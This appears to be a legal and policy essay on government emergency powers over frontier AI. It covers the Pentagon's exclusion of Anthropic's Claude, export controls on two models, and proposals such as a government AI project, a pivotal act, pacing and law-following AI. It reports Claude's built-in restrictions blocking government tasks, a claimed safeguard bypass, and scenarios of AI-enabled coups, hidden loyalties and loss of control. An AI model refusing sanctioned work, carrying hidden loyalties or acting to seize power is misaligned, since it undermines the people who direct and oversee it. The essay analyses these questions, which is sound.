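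The government's case would have been weakest if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own refusals, because that looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could still argue that the DPA applies, since its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute than the DPA. Forced retraining might also compel Anthropic to express values it rejects, if training a model counts as speech, which the courts have not settled.

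Whether or not Hegseth was right on these points, the threat of a DPA order might have been enough to make Anthropic comply, because a company that defies such an order risks criminal penalties. A court also had nothing to review until the government issued an order. Anthropic still refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared that the military would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", and OpenAI soon signed an agreement that allowed any lawful use, according to ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*.

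### The supply-chain exclusions

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label fits badly with the DPA threat, which assumed that Claude was essential. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the more an army depends on a system, the more a supplier's veto can hurt it. It is harder to explain why the National Security Agency reportedly kept using Anthropic's models.

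Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August for the company on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes Lin's finding that the designation was retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security".

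Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that none of this requires a bad motive, so the Act can apply to what Anthropic does with Claude whatever its reasons. He reasoned that "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow.

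The majority could also point to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, and to a dispute between the two sides over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's campaigning for AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their conclusion that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks.

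Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She argued that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a certain risk.

Henderson seems to have the better argument about the wording. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malice, and a company that writes its restrictions into a contract is hiding nothing. The majority is stronger on the practical point. A supplier's good intentions hardly help the officer in charge if its software refuses a task in the middle of an operation. A government answerable to voters also has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how its army fights. But the Pentagon could have avoided the danger of a refusal by ending the contract and buying from another supplier.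 The exclusion also stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which looks more like a penalty than a precaution.

The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motives for the same decision. Lin saw punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Claude excluded regardless of the outcome of the San Francisco case.

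On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

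### June: the letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for checking the most capable AI models before release. Developers could give the government up to thirty days of early access, and security agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified method for testing the models' hacking ability. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance.

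A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had safeguards that sent risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos lacked those safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one named company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

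Commerce sends such letters fairly often, usually to stop chip firms from selling to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in California. The company had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

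Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, and a clause of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither fits well. The regulation covers certain users from certain countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian schoolteacher and a Russian intelligence officer. It is also doubtful that anyone exported anything. Under the rules, letting a foreigner in the United States have controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code.

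Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, with effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled software. That comparison is less convincing because distillation is already happening. Two days before the letter, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that a Chinese competitor had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to query its models tens of millions of times.

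The letter did not explain how foreign military intelligence might use the models, and the government never published a reason, but several accounts circulated. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* traces the dispute to concern that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, and mentions the involvement of Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. A White House adviser said that a trusted partner had found a bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic denied refusing, called the bypass narrow and said that rival models could do the same things. An outside expert who read the paper describing the bypass thought it showed only a model repairing faulty code when asked, not a bypass. Other reports mentioned a customer with ties to Beijing, though the customer may have been a South Korean firm.

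A fair case for the government can be made whichever account is right. A model that finds flaws in software would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service, and Anthropic itself had compared its best systems to cyberweapons. Writing a general rule takes months, and Fable had already been on sale for three days. Publishing the details of a bypass would have told attackers how to use it. These points support a quick, temporary and partly secret order, but they do not explain why Commerce left comparable models from other companies alone. More than a hundred security professionals signed a letter arguing that Mythos was good but not uniquely so, and that the ban took a useful tool away from defenders.

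House members from both parties gave Lutnick until 26 June to set out his legal and technical grounds, and he missed the deadline. On 23 June a legal software company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter. According to the essay *The Wrong Lever*, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, which left a court much less to decide. The review framework that followed the executive order remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot see what standard a model has to meet.

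### Exception, grey hole or power grab?

*The Captured Exception* argues that the order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June should be read together. On its account, the government renounced a general licensing rule and so remained free to decide firm by firm, and whoever holds that freedom is Schmitt's sovereign. Some features of the letter fit this reading. Lutnick addressed it to one firm, applied no published standard, and required in practice what the president had just promised not to require.

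Lutnick, however, claimed to be applying the law, whereas Schmitt's sovereign suspends it. His power came from a statute that Congress passed in 2018 and can amend, though a president could veto the amendment. Hegseth's power also came from statutes, and a judge ruled against him under one of them. The June controls also ended within weeks. The essay, written while the models were still off, anticipated this last point by saying that any restoration would be "a pardon rather than an acquittal". It is true that no court forced Commerce to lift the controls, but if lifting them supports the theory as much as keeping them would have, then nothing that happened in June could have counted against the theory.

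The essay's better argument draws on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller and does not require deciding who is sovereign. Fuller listed ways a command can fail to be law, and the June letter failed in four of them: it singled out one party, kept its grounds secret, demanded the impossible and contradicted the announced rules.

Dyzenhaus's term "grey hole" fits the letter better. The letter had a statutory basis, and a court could still have heard a claim that Commerce had gone beyond the statute or the Constitution. But the 2018 Act removes the usual grounds of challenge, and Cremean (2025), writing before the dispute, concluded that courts will uphold export decisions anyway. The term fits the supply-chain exclusions less well. Anthropic had notice, a hearing and a reasoned opinion with a dissent, and it won one of its two cases. The D.C. Circuit judges did look at the evidence, though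 whether they deferred too much is a question for the rehearing.

The government could not turn off Fable and Mythos itself and relied on Anthropic to do it. In February, it could do without the company's cooperation because competitors were willing to supply the military on the Pentagon's terms. One company's refusal is a weak check on government power when others will take the contract.

None of the three actions was an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses its control of advanced AI to seize power. The Pentagon lost access to Claude, and the June letter left nobody with access to Mythos. The February threat came closest to the danger Forethought warns about, because it concerned what military AI may refuse to do. A contract for "any lawful use" would still rule out unlawful uses, but during an operation the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide which uses were lawful. Amodei's two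 restrictions would have put a limit outside the chain of command, though nobody elected him either, and another chief executive might set worse limits or none. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI, but it had not done so when Hegseth made his threat.

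## Proposals for emergency control of advanced AI and the limits placed on them

In 2026 Hegseth and Lutnick relied on statutes that Congress had written without frontier AI in mind. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this a serious problem even if the export controls on Fable were justified, because officials had to improvise and the company got no due process. People who expect far more dangerous AI have proposed more deliberate arrangements, in which the government builds the technology itself, the first group to have it uses it to stop everyone else, or Congress gives officials the power to halt it.

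### A government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that AI companies' security was so weak that China could steal their work. He thought it absurd to leave such a weapon to a start-up. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run some form of project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The companies might join more or less voluntarily, as defence contractors do.

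Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 also invoked the Manhattan Project, but had the narrower aim of using AI for science at the Energy Department's laboratories. Some recent writers accept Aschenbrenner's premises but propose less. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. When the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised the improvised method but agreed that companies should not decide alone how to deploy such models.

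The case for a single project is that it could guard its models better than several companies can, and that with no domestic rival close behind, it could take the time to stop and fix a dangerous model.

In securitization terms, Aschenbrenner is the speaker, the United States and its allies are the threatened object, and a Chinese superintelligence is the threat. The extraordinary measure is putting a civilian technology under military secrecy. The audience is fairly small, mainly officials, members of Congress and the researchers who would have to move.

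Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) describes how the Chinese leadership similarly presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Zeng thought this could persuade people at home but harm China's AI industry by turning it inwards. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Each government can also cite the other's speeches as evidence that there is a race.

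The Trump administration treated foreign access to an AI model as a security danger in Lutnick's letter, but it has resisted the claim that AI might escape human control. When company heads warned of this in September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People who fear China more than they fear AI will tend to prefer building it faster.

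Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons not to run it. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival, China has a strong motive to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. Haste also makes the developers more likely to lose control of what they build. If they keep control, the people in charge gain the same advantage over opponents at home. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably also defeat any force that Congress or the courts might call on.

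Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing so. The race is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a reliable way to verify restraint would remove much of the reason to race. Their conclusion depends on both governments believing that even the winner would be in danger. A government confident that it could control its own superintelligence might still prefer to win.

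Defenders of a government project answer that private control is unaccountable too. Aschenbrenner would rather trust a constitution that has lasted two centuries than the goodwill of a chief executive. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), complained in June that Anthropic was increasing the imbalance of power by using its top model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else.

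This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't show that the government should build advanced AI itself. When companies build AI and the government regulates them, each has some reason to expose the other's abuses. A single government project would put the developer and the regulator under the same president. Congress could refuse to fund the project at the start, but ending it would be much harder once the president had superintelligence. The project would also depend less on the cooperation of its few hundred researchers as AI took over their work. Forethought recommends avoiding a centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and designing any such project so that nobody can use it for a coup.

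### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally defined a pivotal act as one that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he uses the term for an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In his view, even if one careful group learns to control a powerful AI, others will soon be able to build one and some of them will be careless, so the first group cannot save anyone just by holding back. He also thinks that any AI strong enough to stop the others would be dangerous. He concludes that the group must use such a system for one decisive task while it still has a lead. His usual example is destroying the specialised chips that other developers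 need, though he offers it to show the scale of the task and not as a plan.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, replied in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out, because a lab that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to race it, distrust its safety advice and interfere with its work. Critch also argued that even if somebody must stop dangerous AI everywhere, it doesn't follow that one lab must do so alone. A lab with convincing evidence of the danger could show it to governments, which can lawfully regulate hardware.

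People sympathetic to Yudkowsky doubted that governments would act in time, since states had not even agreed to stop the riskiest virus experiments after Covid-19. That is a fair reason to doubt governments, but it doesn't make a lab's own judgment more reliable, and several labs may be making the same judgment. Suppose ten labs have the means to act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is time to do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts by mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse.

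Like Schmitt, Yudkowsky reasons that the danger is extreme, that the ordinary rules were not made for it, and that somebody must decide when it has arrived and what will end it. But Schmitt was describing a power within a state. A private lab holds no office and claims no legal authority, and its act would affect people in every country, none of whom appointed it. The lab also differs from Gross's official, who breaks the law and then waits for the public's verdict. The lab could hardly wait for one, because a pivotal act has to be irreversible to work, since anyone able to undo it could also restart the dangerous research.

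The lab would need cooperation only from its own staff and its AI. A few engineers might refuse, as some officers did in Seoul, but the number who could do so would be very small.

MIRI later turned to governments, partly because it had come to doubt that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs, which states would enforce with military force if necessary. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and ban research leading towards superintelligence. States would make the decisions under a treaty, and rival powers would have to cooperate. The researchers conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

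In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also wants an international deal, and would pause AI research first to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough.

### Amodei's power to block training

Dario Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, instead outlines a federal law for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with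 roughly the same access as employees.

The law would also slow development by barring a model much more capable than its predecessors from helping to develop the next generation until a waiting period had passed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also wants some control over how fast the whole industry advances.

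The most important proposal here would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that a "well-defined administrative process" must prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that condition after the June letter, but so does any other company a president might dislike.

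The proposal would give officials specific grounds for acting and evidence from outside both the company and the White House. However, the passage on blocking does not name the agency that would decide or settle whether the president could overrule it. It also does not define "unacceptable", set a time limit or explain how far a court could review the decision. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, so these gaps are not surprising, but how they are filled would determine whether the legal power becomes a real constraint or a grey hole. Under a badly drafted statute, a one-page notice issued after a secret meeting might count as an administrative process.

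Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to suit themselves. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he prefers product liability to government approval for ordinary AI products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious, because Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

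Anthropic could probably bear the rules more easily than a new competitor could. But some of Amodei's terms are odd choices for a firm seeking protection from competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. The rules' effect also depends on how they define a frontier model. A high threshold would spare the small businesses Sacks has in mind, but it would also exempt small downloadable models that worry some safety advocates. Liability alone is a poor substitute for the rules because it applies only after the harm, and a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

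Congress had passed nothing by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto any regulation, so supporters might need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

A government may have power over AI development even without a new law. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a given level of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require pacing with almost no preparation. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that people should design the mechanisms now, because policymakers will otherwise turn to a flawed version later.

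### What each safeguard would stop

An expiry date would stop an emergency power from continuing just because nobody bothers to end it, and Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities for renewal would let a minority end it. But if his rule applied to a block on a dangerous model, 21 legislators in 100 could release the model after six months, even if the other 79 thought it might cause a disaster. Rising majorities therefore suit powers to detain or watch people better than restrictions on a machine. For a blocked model, it would make more sense to require the agency to prove its case again every few months. Emergency surveillance also needs a rule that officials lose access to the system and the data when the power expires, because otherwise they could switch the system back on.

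Published criteria would have prevented much of what was arbitrary in June. Commerce would have had to explain why Fable failed a test that comparable models passed, and a court could have checked the explanation. But judges may not be able to assess a threat warning from an AI system. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for an AI system that nobody can fully explain, inside a security establishment that keeps its evidence secret. Independent testers with security clearance would help a judge with both problems, but a coup could still succeed before the first hearing.

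Buying military AI from several suppliers, under separate commanders, would keep a hidden loyalty in one company's systems from giving anyone control of the whole force. Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. However, suppliers that build on the same model could share a flaw, and all of them might obey the same official order. Competition also makes it easier for the government to drop a supplier that objects, as it did with Anthropic. To prevent that, Congress could require the same refusals in every contract.

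LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes an earlier check, which would give Congress a say over important government AI systems, much as the Senate has over senior officials. This might stop a president from replacing soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems before Congress had voted on it.

The remaining safeguard is to train the AI itself to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents and training them to obey a broad range of existing laws. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but current models can read and reason about statutes as written. Such training could restore some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide, and do so at every checkpoint at once.

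Requiring AI systems to obey the law is not enough to prevent power grabs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any lawful instruction. Management then tells the system to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and it complies because no law forbids this. Forethought therefore wants separate rules against inserting secret loyalties and helping with coups. A more basic problem is that a valid emergency decree may change what the law requires, and a system trained to obey the law would then enforce the decree.

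### A decree that the legislature has voted to end

In a hypothetical country with South Korea's rules on martial law, an AI system runs the drones and checkpoints in the capital. Its developers have trained it to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. At 11 pm the president declares martial law, imposes a curfew and forbids the legislature to meet. At 1 am, 190 of the 300 legislators vote to end martial law. Ten minutes later the president orders the system to clear the legislature building and keep enforcing the curfew.

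The system should refuse to clear the building. The constitution gives martial law no authority over the legislature, so that order would have been unlawful even before the vote.

The curfew is a harder case because the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law after the vote, but it is unclear whether the vote itself lifts it. On a literal reading, the curfew remains law until the president acts, which in Seoul took about three and a half hours. The system could spend that time arresting the people who had come to protect the legislators. On another reading, the president is already in breach of the constitution and cannot use that breach to keep the curfew in force. A court might take months to choose between these readings, but the system has to decide at 1:10 whether to enforce the curfew.

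The AI system also has to verify that the vote happened. The president's office tells it that only 140 legislators took part, too few for a majority, and that the broadcast is a fake. If the system relies on the executive for its facts, the president can decide what the law requires by lying about the count. But if it accepts any apparent vote, an invading army could forge one and switch off the capital's defences.

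A statute could settle most of this beforehand by providing that emergency authority ends with the vote itself, and that the speaker's office confirms the result in a digitally signed message over a channel the executive cannot close. If the message conflicted with the president's account, the system would stop making arrests and leave the legislature alone until a court ruled, while air defence and ambulances carried on. Designers would still have to protect the speaker's signing key from theft or coercion, but that is an ordinary security problem and much smaller than having a machine resolve a constitutional crisis unaided.

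These rules would have helped in Seoul but hardly at all in Berlin, because the Reichstag Fire Decree was formally valid and no parliament was sitting to revoke it. A police AI trained only to follow the law might have carried out the arrests of March 1933 more thoroughly than the stormtroopers did.

To refuse, the AI would have needed rules that no decree could change, such as never detaining legislators to alter a vote. An AI company that wrote such rules would be limiting an elected government on its own authority, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic, and an executive that wrote them could remove them. A legislature is the better choice, though a captured one could repeal them too. The rules would be harder to remove if any change required a public vote and then separate retraining by several suppliers. That might take months, so a leader hoping to seize power overnight would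 have to reveal the plan well in advance.
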